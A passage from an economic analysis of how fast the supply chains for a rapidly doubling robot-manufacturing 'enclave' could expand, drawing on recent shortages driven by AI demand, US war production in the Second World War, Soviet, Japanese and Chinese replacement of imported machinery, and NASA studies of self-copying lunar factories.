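Capable robots would ease the shortage of skilled workers, but these companies had none. If robots had been able to wind and assemble transformers, output might have risen much faster, at least until the steel ran short. Robots would have made less difference to SK Hynix, which chose to build less than it could afford. The elasticities are therefore a better guide to the start of an enclave, when people still run the supplier's plant, than to its later years. Even for the start, they may overstate how readily supply would respond. AI companies increased demand in a handful of industries, whereas a robot enclave would order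 gearboxes, magnets and machine tools at the same time, and some of its suppliers would compete with it for the same machines.

### What buyers did instead

Many buyers ordered earlier. American utilities and developers now buy some equipment as much as five years ahead and look for additional suppliers. Turbine customers pay deposits to reserve production slots, and memory customers have signed long-term contracts for more than half of SK Hynix's capacity in 2027 and 2028. These commitments make it less risky for manufacturers to add capacity, though they don't increase output by themselves.

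Other buyers accepted a worse product. The smaller turbines in GE Vernova's recent orders cost more per kilowatt, and some American data centers run partly on diesel generators, which are noisy and dirty. Both make sense for a company that loses more by waiting than by paying extra for power. An enclave that doubled every year would have half as many robots as planned after a year's delay, so it should be willing to pay a great deal for a poor substitute.

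In the US, the Trump administration used the Defense Production Act to classify the supply chains for grid equipment as dangerously constrained, which lets the Department of Energy offer loans and other support. Federal regulators also ordered grid operators to study ways of connecting data centers faster. Faster connections would bring forward the demand for transformers.

Suppliers have been buying other suppliers. GE Vernova acquired the transformer maker Prolec GE and agreed in October 2026 to pay $9 billion for Trench Group, which makes high-voltage equipment. A takeover gives the new owner more control over who gets the output, but it does not add factories.

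Some technology companies want to avoid the queues. Elon Musk and other executives are considering data centers in orbit, where solar panels could supply power without a grid connection. Musk's Terafab would supply him with chips, but not in volume before the second half of 2028. Samsung and Micron expect to have opened their new memory plants by then. A buyer who starts making a scarce part only after a shortage begins may wait as long as one who stays in the queue.

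## Materials and machine tools in the Second World War

American factories raised their output of munitions, which included everything from ammunition and trucks to aircraft and warships, about twenty-two-fold between 1940 and 1944. Makers of transformers and turbines have expanded far more slowly since 2024. Like an enclave, the armed forces kept ordering more metal, bearings and machine tools from industries that had mostly served civilians.

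| Year | Munitions, at 1943 costs | Machine tools |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | no figure | $0.20 billion |
| 1940 | $2.8 billion | $0.45 billion |
| 1941 | $8.5 billion | $0.78–0.84 billion |
| 1942 | $31.6 billion | $1.5 billion (forecast) |
| 1943 | $56.4 billion | less than in 1942 |
| 1944 | $61.3 billion | less than in 1942 |

The War Production Board, which oversaw the American war economy from January 1942, compiled the munitions figures, and *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) reprints them. The machine tool figures come from *Time* magazine and are not adjusted for price increases.

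### Machine tools

New munitions plants needed machine tools before they could produce anything, so tool output peaked before munitions output, in 1942 according to American Machinist. Time's *$2,000,000,000 Worth of Tools* reports that deliveries rose from $200 million in 1939 to $840 million in 1941, and the toolmakers' workforce grew from 43,000 to 110,000. Time's *Tooling up for 44-54?* gives the trade association's lower figure for 1941 and its forecast for 1942. If the forecast was right, output grew 7.5-fold from 1939 to 1942, or 96 percent a year.

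In December 1942 the War Production Board announced that toolmakers had over $1 billion of unfilled orders, enough for nine months of production, which implies annual output of at least $1.3 billion. The same announcement, carried in the Wairarapa Times-Age's *Machine Tools* (1942), put output at fifteen times the 1939 level, or $3 billion a year, which doesn't fit the order figures.

Toolmakers got much of their early growth from buildings they already had. Time's *1940, The First Year of War Economy* reports that they added 30 percent to their floor space by the end of 1940 and more than doubled their output that year. According to an account reproduced in *1941 mechanical engineering* (2013), some trained enough new mechanics to run two or three shifts, and other companies made parts or even complete machines for them on contract.

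Most toolmakers had resisted pressure to expand in 1940 and wanted to ration their customers instead, even though their backlog had reached about a year of output at full capacity. William Knudsen, the General Motors president Roosevelt had brought in to help organise defence production, scolded them for subcontracting too little. But they had reason to be cautious, because demand for machine tools depends on how much capacity other industries are adding and falls once the new plants have their machines. By American Machinist's count, the industry made more tools between 1940 and 1943 than in the previous forty years, and a country with that many new machines would not need many more for a while.

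The government also decided who got the tools. Carmakers were normally the biggest customers, but from March 2, 1941 officials restricted deliveries and told toolmakers to stop their civilian business, Time reported. Defence plants could therefore get more tools even before toolmakers increased their output.

By the earlier estimate, a robot enclave that doubled every year would need all the world's machine tools after about ten years if machine tool output kept growing at 2.4 percent. If toolmakers also repeated the 7.5-fold expansion of 1939–1942, the enclave could double almost three more times before reaching that limit.

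### Priority ratings for metal

In the early years of the build-up, the government directed steel, copper and aluminium to war plants mainly through priority ratings. Officials rated each contract, and manufacturers had to fill A-1 orders before A-2 orders, and so on. An official who gave every contract an A-1 couldn't be blamed if one was late, so A-1 ratings multiplied. Contractors could also rate the orders they placed with their own suppliers, and they tended to choose A-1 too. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, and later added higher ratings, up to AAA.

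The ratings ranked orders but did not limit their number. Suppose a mill can ship 100 tons of steel and has A-1 orders for 150. A-2 customers get nothing, a third of the A-1 steel goes undelivered, and the ratings don't determine which A-1 customers should wait. In the summer and autumn of 1942, dozens and perhaps hundreds of production lines stopped briefly because they ran out of materials, according to *Full Tide of War*, part of the US Bureau of the Budget's official history.

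The War Production Board then tried to decide how much of each material every large plant could buy. This Production Requirements Plan became compulsory for about 10,000 contractors in October 1942. It revealed large hoards of materials, but the board had too few staff to run it, and the army and some large manufacturers called it unworkable.

### The feasibility dispute

No method of allocating metal could have filled all the orders, because the armed forces had asked for more than the country could make. In January 1942, the War Production Board added up their programmes for the year and got a total of about $60 billion, compared with an estimated limit of $40 billion. The economist Simon Kuznets set out the problem in a memo in March. On October 6, Robert Nathan, who chaired the board's planning committee, presented a committee report showing that the $115 billion programme for 1943 was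 also impossible.

Military leaders defended their programmes, and some saw high targets as a way to get the most out of industry. The board replied that impossible targets lowered useful output. Factories got ahead of schedule on easy items and fell behind on the difficult ones that had to go with them. Inspectors found some shipyards holding steel they couldn't use for another 18 months, while other yards urgently needed steel for escort ships. Each supplier also ordered extra machines and materials to expand, which increased the load on its own suppliers. *Full Tide of War* calls the result a threat of "industrial self-strangulation".

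According to HistoryNet, the military accepted only after two weeks of argument that its targets shouldn't be far above the estimated maximum. The army cut its supply programme for 1942 from $62 billion in February to $31 billion in November, about what it received. Industry as a whole produced 10 percent more in 1942 than the economists' estimated limit, so they had been slightly too pessimistic, but they were much closer than the armed forces.

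A planner inside an enclave could make the same mistake. If the enclave can get gearboxes for 10,000 robots but orders motors and frames for 15,000, it ties up money and suppliers' capacity in parts it can't use yet. The owners would do better to find the scarcest input first and order the rest to match.

### Did rationing metal raise output?

In November 1942 the War Production Board announced the Controlled Materials Plan. Each government agency that needed metal, such as the navy, estimated how much steel, copper and aluminium its programmes would use. The board compared these requests with expected supply and allotted each agency a share. The agency had to cut its programmes to fit its allotment, which it divided among its main contractors, and they passed shares on to their suppliers. Mills shipped metal only for orders that carried an allotment number, which worked like a ration coupon.

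Agencies asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel for the last quarter of 1943, but supply was about 15.4 million. The board allotted 16.7 million, slightly more than the mills could make, and the agencies passed on only 15.9 million. Seven agencies took part at first and fourteen by August 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Interrelated Methods Distribution Materials and Fabricated Parts* (1943).

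Many historians credit the plan with the jump in munitions output between 1942 and 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff tested this statistically with monthly figures. Output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory in July 1943. They found that total output grew faster from January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slower from around the end of 1943, with no change in growth between those dates. Metal was also becoming plentiful. In the last quarter of 1943, contractors received allotments for only 88 percent of the available aluminium.

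One explanation is that output rose sharply in 1942 and 1943 because it had taken that long to build and equip the plants, and that high profits drew companies into war work. Alcoa, the main aluminium producer, was slow to expand until a government corporation offered contracts with good profits and little risk. Alcoa's output then tripled between 1941 and 1943.

The monthly figures are strong evidence that the plan did not cause the surge in total output. They are weaker evidence about whether factories made the right mix of goods, because an index of total munitions can rise while ships sit unfinished for lack of valves. They also don't show that the feasibility dispute was pointless, since its main purpose was to stop agencies from ordering the wrong things.

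By then, parts had become scarcer than metal for many programmes. A shipyard could have all the steel it needed for the quarter and still be short of motors or valves. Parts makers generally had to fill orders with the same top rating in date order, so the navy might get electrical equipment for ships a year from launch while the army waited for parts it needed at once. The board was already scheduling the production and delivery of a few scarce items, including machine tools and jewel bearings, and in February 1943 it began scheduling other critical components. Buyers needed the board's approval to order the scarcest parts, and the board could choose which factory got the order. A more detailed scheme traced each part through every subcontractor to the finished weapon, but it required too much paperwork, and the board simplified it in early 1944.

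Bearings were among the scarce components, as they might be for an enclave. The wartime government could find out who was waiting for them and move orders between factories. An enclave can do this among its own plants, but it would have to pay an outside bearing company to serve the machine-tool builder before other customers.

### Synthetic rubber

Japan's entry into the war cut off more than 90 percent of US imports of natural rubber. On July 1, 1942 the United States had 578,000 long tons in stock and expected to import another 53,000 by January 1944. The armed forces and other essential users needed 842,000 tons over those eighteen months, not counting tyres for private cars. Synthetic rubber had to fill the 211,000-ton gap, but industry could make little of it before 1943.

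The government was already building plants to make 800,000 tons of synthetic rubber a year. In September 1942 a committee under the financier Bernard Baruch recommended raising this to 1.1 million tons and rationing petrol to reduce tyre wear. The schedule for 1943 called for about 516,000 tons of synthetic rubber of all kinds, but officials calculated that a four-month delay could leave too little for the army and essential civilian traffic. The new rubber director, William Jeffers, got the plants built, competing with the aircraft and escort ship programmes for the same components.

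According to Denain and Rivière, building the industry from almost nothing took four years. The stockpile, which would last about a year at the planned rate of use, gave the country much of the time it needed. A stockpile helps a fast-growing enclave less. If use doubled every year, a supply that would last twelve months at the current rate would last only nine.

The country could also have avoided much of the emergency. The CIA's *Strategic Materials in World War II* points out that the Allies controlled the sources of natural rubber throughout the prewar years but failed to stockpile enough.

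### How much faster production grew

Denain and Rivière compare yearly growth before and after a sudden rise in demand. A figure of 2 means that output doubled each year.

| Product | Yearly growth factor before | Yearly growth factor after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| US tanks | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
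| US synthetic rubber | about 1 | 4.65 | 5 months |

In the cases they consider most comparable to robots, the growth factor rose 1.4 to 2.2 times. This range excludes rubber, which started from so little that a few large plants would multiply its output. They estimate that the same increase would let established types of robot, such as robotic arms and drones, double every 10 to 16 months.

The same method could be applied to reducers, whose output grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year in the baseline. Multiplying that by 1.4 to 2.2 gives a factor of 2 to 3.1, so reducer supply could grow fast enough for an enclave that doubled every year. That is probably too optimistic, because fighters and tanks are finished products, and their makers could take parts from civilian industries. Machine tools are a better comparison, because other factories need them, as they do reducers. Machine tool output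 almost doubled every year for three years, which is slightly slower than the growth such an enclave would need once it was buying the whole supply.

### Would an enclave's suppliers do as well?

When the United States entered the war at the end of 1941, five million Americans were still unemployed, as Gropman (1996) notes in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*. Landon-Lane and Rockoff find that munitions output grew faster in months when more people were out of work. The country also had abundant raw materials, and no enemy bombed its factories. Soviet tank makers had to expand during an invasion, although Soviet industry had installed foreign machinery before the war and received thousands of American machine tools during it.

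Car plants provided another reserve of workers and machines. According to the U.S. Department of War's *During WWII, Industries Transitioned From Peacetime to Wartime Production*, carmakers built about three million cars in 1941 and only 139 more during the rest of the war, having turned to guns, tanks and aircraft engines. Modern car plants could probably switch to assembling robots, but fewer could grind precision reducers. The wartime government could order civilian production to stop, whereas an enclave would have to outbid car buyers for the same workers and machines.

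Labour shortages held back production. Copper mines produced more than a million tons in both 1942 and 1943 but couldn't sustain that output, partly because they had lost skilled workers and lacked machinery. Many war workers were also new to their jobs. Kuznets estimated that in the first half of 1943, war industries were only about 75 percent as efficient as comparable industries had been in 1939.

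Ilzetzki (2024), in *Learning by Necessity*, studied production lines in US aircraft plants and found that when demand rose, plants already near full capacity found better production methods, outsourced more work and reduced absenteeism, while those with room to spare mostly used more of their capacity. High demand and high productivity often go together because buyers order more from good plants, and Chodorow-Reich (2021), in *Discussion*, stresses how hard it is to separate cause from effect. Ilzetzki therefore used changes in the military's need for different types of aircraft, which altered a plant's orders for reasons unrelated to how well it was run.

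In an earlier version of the study, Ilzetzki (2021) estimated that productivity rose by 0.2 percent for every 1 percent increase in demand. If the same held for a gearbox maker, a doubling of orders would raise its productivity by about 15 percent (2^0.2 = 1.15). To fill those orders, it would still need 74 percent more workers, machines and materials.

The war is a poor guide to how long such growth can last. Munitions output rose by only 9 percent in 1944, largely because the armed forces had begun to cut their orders. Until then it had grown mostly by taking up idle workers and plants and displacing civilian goods, and an enclave could grow in the same way while it was small. Munitions output doubled more than four times between 1940 and 1944, while the economy as a whole grew by 52 percent between 1939 and 1944. A few more doublings at that pace would have required more steel, machines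 and workers than the whole country had.

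## How industrializing countries replaced imported machinery

American munitions output grew quickly for about four years. The Soviet Union, Japan and China expanded their factories quickly for much longer. They first bought machines abroad and later built most of their own, and each country paid for its imports differently.

### Who would pay for Soviet industry?

Russia already made some of its own machinery before the first five-year plan began in 1928. Domestic makers supplied 55 percent of the machinery sold there in 1912, according to *Western Technology in the Soviet Union*, a chapter of a 1979 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Russia relied more on imports for machine tools, but the domestic share rose from 34 percent in 1930 to 91 percent in 1937, according to Goble (2021).

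The Soviet government had to pay for the foreign machines largely with farm products, and its relations with the peasants were already bad. State industry sold peasants tools and cloth and bought their grain. By October 1923 industrial prices were at 276 percent of their 1913 level and farm prices at 89 percent, so a plough cost about three times as much grain as before the First World War. Leon Trotsky called this gap the price scissors, because the two lines on a graph opened like blades.

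The economist Yevgeni Preobrazhensky argued in *The New Economics* (1926) that the Soviet state should fund industry by keeping the prices of factory goods high relative to what peasants were paid for their crops. State industry was too small to finance its own expansion, and the Bolsheviks had made foreign borrowing very difficult by repudiating the tsar's debts. The high prices would work like a tax on the peasants but would be easier to collect.

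Nikolai Bukharin, then one of the party's leaders, objected that peasants could sell less grain. If the state cuts the grain price by 10 percent and peasants respond by selling 10 percent less, the state saves money on each tonne but has less grain to export. Bukharin wanted cheaper factory goods, so that richer peasants would buy more of them and industry would grow with its market, but his plan would have been slow.

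*Commerce and demolition in Tsarist and Soviet Russia* (Woodruff, 2005) describes how peasants held back grain when the state offered low prices in the late 1920s, and how grain exports fell sharply. Stalin responded by forcing peasants into collective farms so that the state could take the grain directly, whereas Preobrazhensky's book had relied on prices and taxes.

An enclave's suppliers could refuse to sell, as the peasants could before collectivization. If a single owner controlled all the robots, it could charge gearbox makers more for them, but the makers would have fewer robots and less reason to expand.

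### Paying with grain as its price fell

Soviet grain exports rose from about 0.2 million tonnes in 1929 to 4.8 million in 1930, just as the Great Depression was lowering grain prices. Commodity prices fell much faster than prices of manufactured goods, so it took more grain and timber to buy each machine, and the government exported more to make up for it. "If we can export grain, the credits will come," Stalin wrote in 1930, in a letter Woodruff quotes. Suppliers gave only short-term credit, and repaying it required still more exports. The exports continued, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Soviet Grain Exports* notes, through the famine of 1932–33, which killed millions of people.

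Low export prices also widened the conflict within Russia. In *The Great Transformation* (1944), Karl Polanyi argued that these low prices restricted the country's machinery imports, which held back industry and left peasants with fewer goods in exchange for their grain. *Depression Stalinism* finds that his analysis has roughly held up.

The Depression helped the Soviet Union in one way, because machinery makers elsewhere had few other customers. Rozengol'ts (1934) reports in *Russia's Economic Growth* that the Soviet share of machinery exports from nine large countries rose from 17 percent in 1928–29 to between 45 and 50 percent in 1932. He was the Soviet trade commissar and had reason to boast, but British exports of metalworking machine tools to the Soviet Union also rose, from £1.4 million in 1931 to £2.6 million in 1932, according to Hansard (1933), the record of Parliament. Total Soviet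 spending on imported equipment more than halved in 1932, so the Soviet share rose mostly because other buyers cut back even more.

Credit was expensive for the Soviet Union even in a slump. *The Economic Origins of Soviet Autarky 1927/28-1934* (Dohan, 1976) cites complaints that German firms charged special "Russian prices". The discount rate on bills issued by Amtorg, the Soviet trading company in New York, was 27 percent before it fell to 10 percent in early 1934.

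### Buying the plant instead of the product

The Soviet Union imported tractors and then the equipment to make them. Rozengol'ts puts spending on imported tractors at over 225 million gold rubles and on equipment for the tractor plants at 75 to 80 million. Dohan cites a similar figure for the equipment, 69 million for three plants. The country also imported equipment for car plants, a hydroelectric station and a ball-bearing plant. The robot factory has the same choice: it can buy gearboxes every year or buy grinding machines once to make its own.

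Foreign engineers provided the designs for Soviet plants. American firms such as Ford and General Electric laid out many of the plants, and nearly half of the installed equipment came from Germany, often built to American specifications. Most of the foreign engineers had left by 1932. Until 1941, production gains in most industries came from installing and expanding these plants, according to *Western Technology in the Soviet Union*.

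Sutton's *Western Technology and Soviet Economic Development, 1930-1945* describes how an American company, Koppers, built the Magnitogorsk steelworks' first coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for blast furnaces. The machinery, piping and firebrick came mainly from Germany, the special castings came from the United States, and Soviet industry made only the structural steel. Unskilled crews wore out the ovens so quickly that Koppers's engineers doubted they would last five of their intended twenty years.

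Soviet factories then copied one standard Koppers design, at first with some imported parts. No foreign company built another system after 1933. Coke output rose from 7.1 million tonnes in 1932 to 23 million in 1940, when the copies produced over 60 percent of the total. Sutton finds almost no technical improvement over the original, but copying was enough for rapid growth.

In the official index in the Soviet statistical yearbook for 1963, machine-building and metalworking output was 1.8 times its 1913 level in 1928, 7 times in 1932 and 20 times in 1937. Output therefore grew 40 percent a year from 1928 to 1932 and 23 percent a year from 1932 to 1937. Soviet indexes of this kind probably overstate growth, and it is unclear how much of the slowdown was due to lower imports, since the industry was also much larger by then. Even at the official rates, machinery output took two years to double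 while imports were high and more than three years afterwards.

### Did the Soviet Union stop importing because it could?

Rozengol'ts claimed that there was "not a machine we cannot manufacture". He said spending on imported equipment had fallen from over 600 million rubles in 1931 to roughly 60 million in 1933. The customs figures in his article roughly match his total for 1931 but add up to 136 million for 1933.

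Dohan argues that the fall in trade was unplanned. Export earnings had collapsed, and about 625 million rubles of foreign debt came due in 1933, roughly what the country had spent on equipment in 1931. Soviet analysts at the time tied the import cuts to these problems and said many industries still needed foreign machines. By 1938, the official explanation was that domestic industry had made the imports unnecessary. Dohan's account is more convincing because the analysts' earlier explanation, which supports it, was less flattering to the government and fits the debt figures.

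The most advanced machines still came from abroad. In 1933 a turbogenerator plant in Kharkov obtained a German lathe that weighed 477 tonnes and could machine parts over nine metres across. Goble notes that the country imported high-end machine tools from Germany as late as 1940–41. If the 91 percent domestic share is measured by number of machines rather than by value, it understates the dependence on imports, since the imported 9 percent included some of the most expensive machines.

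Soviet machinery imports later recovered, and supplied about a sixth of newly installed equipment in 1971–75, according to a paper published by UNIDO, the United Nations agency for industrial development. One estimate of their share during the first five-year plan is 13 to 14 percent. The two figures may use different definitions, but they don't suggest that the Soviet Union became permanently independent of imported machinery.

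The Soviet Union is a poor example of successful development because of the harm to its people. Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2013) estimate that Stalin's policies reduced welfare by the equivalent of 24 percent of consumption between 1928 and 1940.

### Japan's growth and its foreign currency

Japan bought advanced machinery and the rights to foreign technology in the 1950s. It paid with exports such as textiles, and American military spending during and after the Korean War brought in more dollars. The government decided which companies could use the scarce foreign currency.

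Shortages of foreign currency interrupted Japan's growth in 1953–54, 1957–58, 1961–62 and 1964. In each boom, companies ordered machines and raw materials, imports rose faster than exports, and the central bank's reserves fell. The Bank of Japan then restricted lending. Companies postponed investment and used up their stocks of materials, so imports fell, and after about a year the bank could relax its restrictions. Thirlwall found that trade would have allowed Japan to grow even faster between 1951 and 1973, but this result for the whole period doesn't show the interruptions, because the large surpluses came late.

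A 1956 Japanese law provided low-interest loans and other help to makers of machine tools and of parts that many industries use, including gears and bearings. Governments more often favour finished products such as cars. By the late 1970s Japan exported far more machine tools than it imported, and in 1982 it overtook the United States as the largest producer. Replacing imports therefore took around twenty years, compared with seven in the Soviet figures, but Japanese machines could compete abroad.

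South Korea also developed a machine-tool industry, but its imports in 1995 were about four times as high as in 1980 (CIA, *Handbook of International Statistics*, 1997).

| Machine-tool imports, millions of dollars | 1980 | 1985 | 1990 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 221 | 219 | 652 | 531 |
| South Korea | 344 | 229 | 851 | 1,400 |

In 1995 South Korea bought 2.6 times as many foreign machine tools by value as Japan, though its economy was roughly a tenth of the size. This was not necessarily a failure. The United Nations Centre for Industrial Development had already observed that building a national machine-tool industry may not reduce imports. A growing country can make more of its own standard machines and spend the savings on better foreign ones. An enclave could do the same, and its import content would fall while its total purchases rose.

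### China and the 35 chokepoints

China had much less trouble paying for imported machinery. It has exported more goods than it has imported every year since 1994, and foreign companies brought machinery with them when they built factories there. In the mid-2000s those companies produced more than half of the country's exports.

Many industries replaced imported machinery quickly. Chinese solar manufacturers bought production lines from Europe and the United States in the 2000s, but domestic equipment makers had taken over most of that business by the late 2010s. In 2025 China made about €27 billion of the world's €76 billion of machine tools, according to VDW.

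Some dependencies lasted much longer. In 2018 the state-run newspaper Science and Technology Daily published articles on 35 technologies that China couldn't make well enough or in large enough quantities. *35 key stranglehold technologies*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translates an official summary of the series. The list includes lithography machines, bearing steel, and the tactile sensors and control algorithms of industrial robots. CSET finds that dependence was most acute for high-end electronic components and special steels, where one or a few companies dominated the market.

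China's progress since then has been uneven:

| Technology on the 2018 list | Later progress |
|---|---|
| Lidar (laser sensors for vehicles) and battery separators | Chinese companies became the largest producers |
| Smartphone operating systems | Huawei released one without Android code in 2024 |
| Main bearings for tunnelling machines | The Chinese Academy of Sciences announced one over eight metres across in 2023 |
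| Heavy gas turbines | A 50-megawatt model entered commercial service in 2023; the largest foreign models produce over ten times as much |
| Aircraft engine nacelles (housings) | The C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with Western engines and nacelles |
| Lithography machines | China still has no commercial supplier of EUV machines |

The first row is the strongest evidence, because foreign customers who could buy elsewhere choose Chinese products. The announcement of one giant bearing is much weaker evidence, because the bearing has to run underground for years before anyone knows how good it is. The number of the 35 that China has overcome therefore depends on whether a first working example counts.

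Lack of knowledge was only part of the problem. Chinese companies often preferred to buy vital components from trusted foreign suppliers, according to CSET's *Summary of Chokepoints*. This makes sense for each buyer. If a bearing makes up 2 percent of a tunnelling machine's cost, getting it for half the price saves 1 percent, while a failure can stop work on the whole tunnel. But a domestic bearing maker that never gets an order can't learn from how its bearings fail in use. Export controls have since weakened this preference by making foreign suppliers less dependable.

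An enclave with one owner could put its own untested bearings into a few hundred robots and accept that some would break, whereas competing owners would each prefer to let someone else try the bearings first.

### Which machines came first?

The three countries replaced imported machines in a broadly similar order. They first made simple machines that factories needed in large numbers, then copies of more complex equipment in a few standard designs. They made the largest and most precise machines late, along with some of the materials and components inside them. A country could export a product while still importing better versions. In the late 1930s Soviet engineers were designing cement plants for Turkey and Iran, although most of the kilns in Soviet cement plants were foreign.

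The economist Albert Hirschman argued in a 1968 article that industry in Latin America worked backwards from the finished product. Countries usually began with final assembly, using imported parts. Once assembly had created enough demand for a part, someone could profitably make it at home, and then the same could happen with the machines and materials used to make that part.

Suppose, for example, that a gearbox plant for the robot factory is worth building if it can sell 50,000 gearboxes a year, and a grinding machine plant if it can sell 200 machines a year. Each grinding machine finishes 5,000 gearboxes a year. A factory that makes 3,000 robots a year uses 60,000 gearboxes, enough to justify a gearbox plant, but doubling that plant's output takes only 12 more grinding machines. If output doubles every year, the factory will need 200 new grinding machines a year after about four years,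 when it is making 50,000 robots a year.

Hirschman also saw that the process might stop because assemblers who can import good parts cheaply may oppose a domestic supplier, whose parts could be worse or more expensive. Chinese buyers of bearings behaved in much the same way fifty years later.

Soviet planners ordered steelworks, tractor plants and a bearing plant within a few years of each other, rather than waiting for manufacturers' demand to bring about domestic production of their inputs, as Hirschman described. Japan also supported gear and bearing production ahead of that demand. A government can do this if it knows which parts industry will need, and the owner of an enclave would know that fairly well from its own designs.

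The physicist César Hidalgo and three colleagues took a different approach in *The Product Space Conditions the Development of Nations* (2007). They measured how closely two products are related by how often the same countries export both. A country counts as strong in a product if the product's share of its exports is larger than its share of world exports. Then

proximity of A and B = countries strong in both ÷ countries strong in A or countries strong in B, whichever number is larger.

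If 30 countries are strong in robots, 40 in gearboxes and 20 in both, the proximity between the two products is 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5. Hidalgo and his colleagues found that countries mostly moved into products close to those they already exported. Many kinds of machinery are close to one another, while oil and tropical crops are far from most other goods.

The product space can explain why China has not made advanced lithography machines, which Hirschman's account can't. China buys more chips than any other country, so low demand did not stop it. The machines require optics, light sources and precision stages that have little in common with assembling phones. The product space also suggests that an enclave that makes robots would move fairly easily into gearboxes and machine tools but have more trouble with chips and special steels, even if it used a lot of both.

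The measure doesn't show why products are related. Countries may export both robots and gearboxes because the same machinists can make both, or because both need reliable electricity and good ports. If the reason is human skill, the pattern could change when AI does the work. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn many tasks more or less together. If they do, distant products would be easier to start making.

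### Countries that kept importing

These three countries were chosen because they succeeded, so they are little evidence of how often replacement works. An early survey published by UNIDO found that developing countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America imported most of their metalworking machines. Argentina, Brazil and India were among the few that made any.

Argentina had a large domestic industry by the 1950s, protected from foreign competition by tariffs and import controls. Its factories still needed imported machinery, fuel and parts, and farm exports had to pay for them. Whenever industry grew quickly, the country ran short of foreign currency and the government had to slow the economy, much as in Japan. But Japanese manufacturers became able to export their products, so each boom could go further than the last. Argentina's protected factories charged too much to export, and the crises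 continued.

Import replacement can also be reversed. Russia made about 74,000 machine tools in 1990, but Goble reports that the industry collapsed after the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. Even a toolmaker that can replace imports needs customers who keep building factories, but Russia's customers could now buy foreign machines, and most had little money to invest in any.

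## Engineering studies of which parts to make first

Countries replacing imports could keep buying whatever they couldn't yet make. Since 1980, engineers have studied a factory on the Moon that copies itself, which is harder because every part it can't make has to arrive by rocket. The best-known design is in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the report of a NASA summer study (Freitas and Gilbreath, eds., 1982).

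### Three ways to measure closure

Closure by mass can differ widely from closure by value, as the earlier robot example showed. Engineers can also measure closure by counting types of part. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016), a plan first published in 2013, lists the equipment for a small lunar factory, including excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, printers and three robots. The equipment weighs 7,675 kilograms, of which electronics account for 390. If the factory could make everything except the electronics, its closure by mass would be about 95 percent.

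| Measure | Made by the factory | Bought in | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 7,285 kg | 390 kg | 95% |
| Value | $364,000 | $780,000 | 32% |
| Part types | 1,400 | 600 | 70% |

The masses come from the plan. The values use invented prices of $50 per kilogram for machinery and $2,000 for electronics, and the counts of part types are also invented.

Mass is the natural measure for a lunar factory because launch costs depend on weight, but an enclave on Earth would pay for its imports by value. If it sold each set of equipment for the value in the table, it would have to sell about two of every three sets just to buy the electronics for the next sets. High closure figures from space studies are therefore a poor guide to how much an enclave would have to import.

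The number of part types shows how many production methods engineers still have to master, but the count depends on how finely they divide the machine. The NASA team gave the example of a robot that "reproduces" just by inserting a fuse into another robot. Its closure looks nearly complete because somebody else has built the rest of the second robot.

Making every type of part isn't enough. In *Feasibility*, the engineering section of the NASA report, the team also asks whether the factory can make enough of each part, and make them fast enough. *Are self replicating machines feasible* adds that full closure has to include the tools that make the parts.

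Those tools contain parts of their own. If a robot factory starts making gearboxes, it needs grinding machines, and these contain spindles and controls that it may not make. Suppose a machine has 1,000 part types and making each one requires, on average, r new types, which in turn require others. The total is

1,000 ÷ (1 − r),

or 2,000 types if r is 0.5 and 10,000 if r is 0.9. At r = 1 or above, the list never ends. Since human industry as a whole makes all its own machines, the list must end somewhere, but the NASA team didn't know how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

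### NASA's lunar factory

The team designed a 100-tonne "seed" factory that would mine lunar soil, refine it and make its own weight in new equipment each working year. The seed's mass and copying time were trial values. Freitas and Zachary (1981) explain that 100 tonnes was roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed and fell between earlier estimates for other self-copying systems. They call their figures for the factory's components crude estimates.

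Under these assumptions, if each factory builds one copy a year, ten working years yield 512 factories producing 51,200 tonnes a year. The study's larger figure, about a million tonnes a year after ten working years, assumes that all the factories work together on each copy. A group of N factories then needs only 1/N of a year per copy, and their number grows 2.7-fold each working year instead of doubling. A shortage of one part would prevent this speedup, because making more of the other parts wouldn't finish a copy sooner. The study's table also counts each working year as two calendar years, so reaching a million tonnes a year would take twenty calendar years.

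NASA's engineers thought complete closure was possible in principle but suggested that importing the last 5 to 10 percent might be cheaper. They called these imports "vitamin parts" and gave microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as examples. Earlier studies had estimated that 90 to 96 percent closure was achievable, but for space factories that made other products rather than copies of themselves.

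They also proposed a series of demonstrations. A robot would first assemble a copy of itself from supplied parts, then make useful products, then make all the parts from metal bars and sheets, and finally start from ore. Hirschman described the same backward route, from assembly to materials, in Latin America.

### Importing the electronics first

Metzger and colleagues start with equipment that can't copy itself. Their first machines build a cruder second generation, and later generations improve until the lunar industry needs nothing from Earth. The plan replaces imported electronics in this order:

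| Generation | Electronics made on the Moon | What still comes from Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | complete machines |
| 2 | none at first, then crude components | complete electronics boxes |
| 3 | 90% | chips |
| 4 | 95% | chips, including those for the first lithography machines |
| 5 | 99% | almost nothing |
| 6 | 100% | nothing |

These percentages are targets that Metzger and colleagues put into a spreadsheet. In the fastest version, 41 tonnes of launched equipment grow into as much as 40,000 tonnes of industry with 100,000 robots. If electronics stayed at 5 percent of mass, they would total about 2,000 tonnes. Even a small imported share would therefore eventually need far more launches than the original equipment did.

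The plan also depends on fast manufacturing. It assumes that each printer makes 0.5 kilograms of parts an hour, while commercial printers at the time made 0.10 to 0.15. At those speeds, a generation could take ten years. Metzger and colleagues suggest printing moulds and casting the parts in iron or aluminium, which is quicker when a factory needs many identical pieces. Lithography machines are a bigger problem. The team expects that after another couple of decades of progress, robots will build them as easily as people do, but it has no design for a lunar chip plant.

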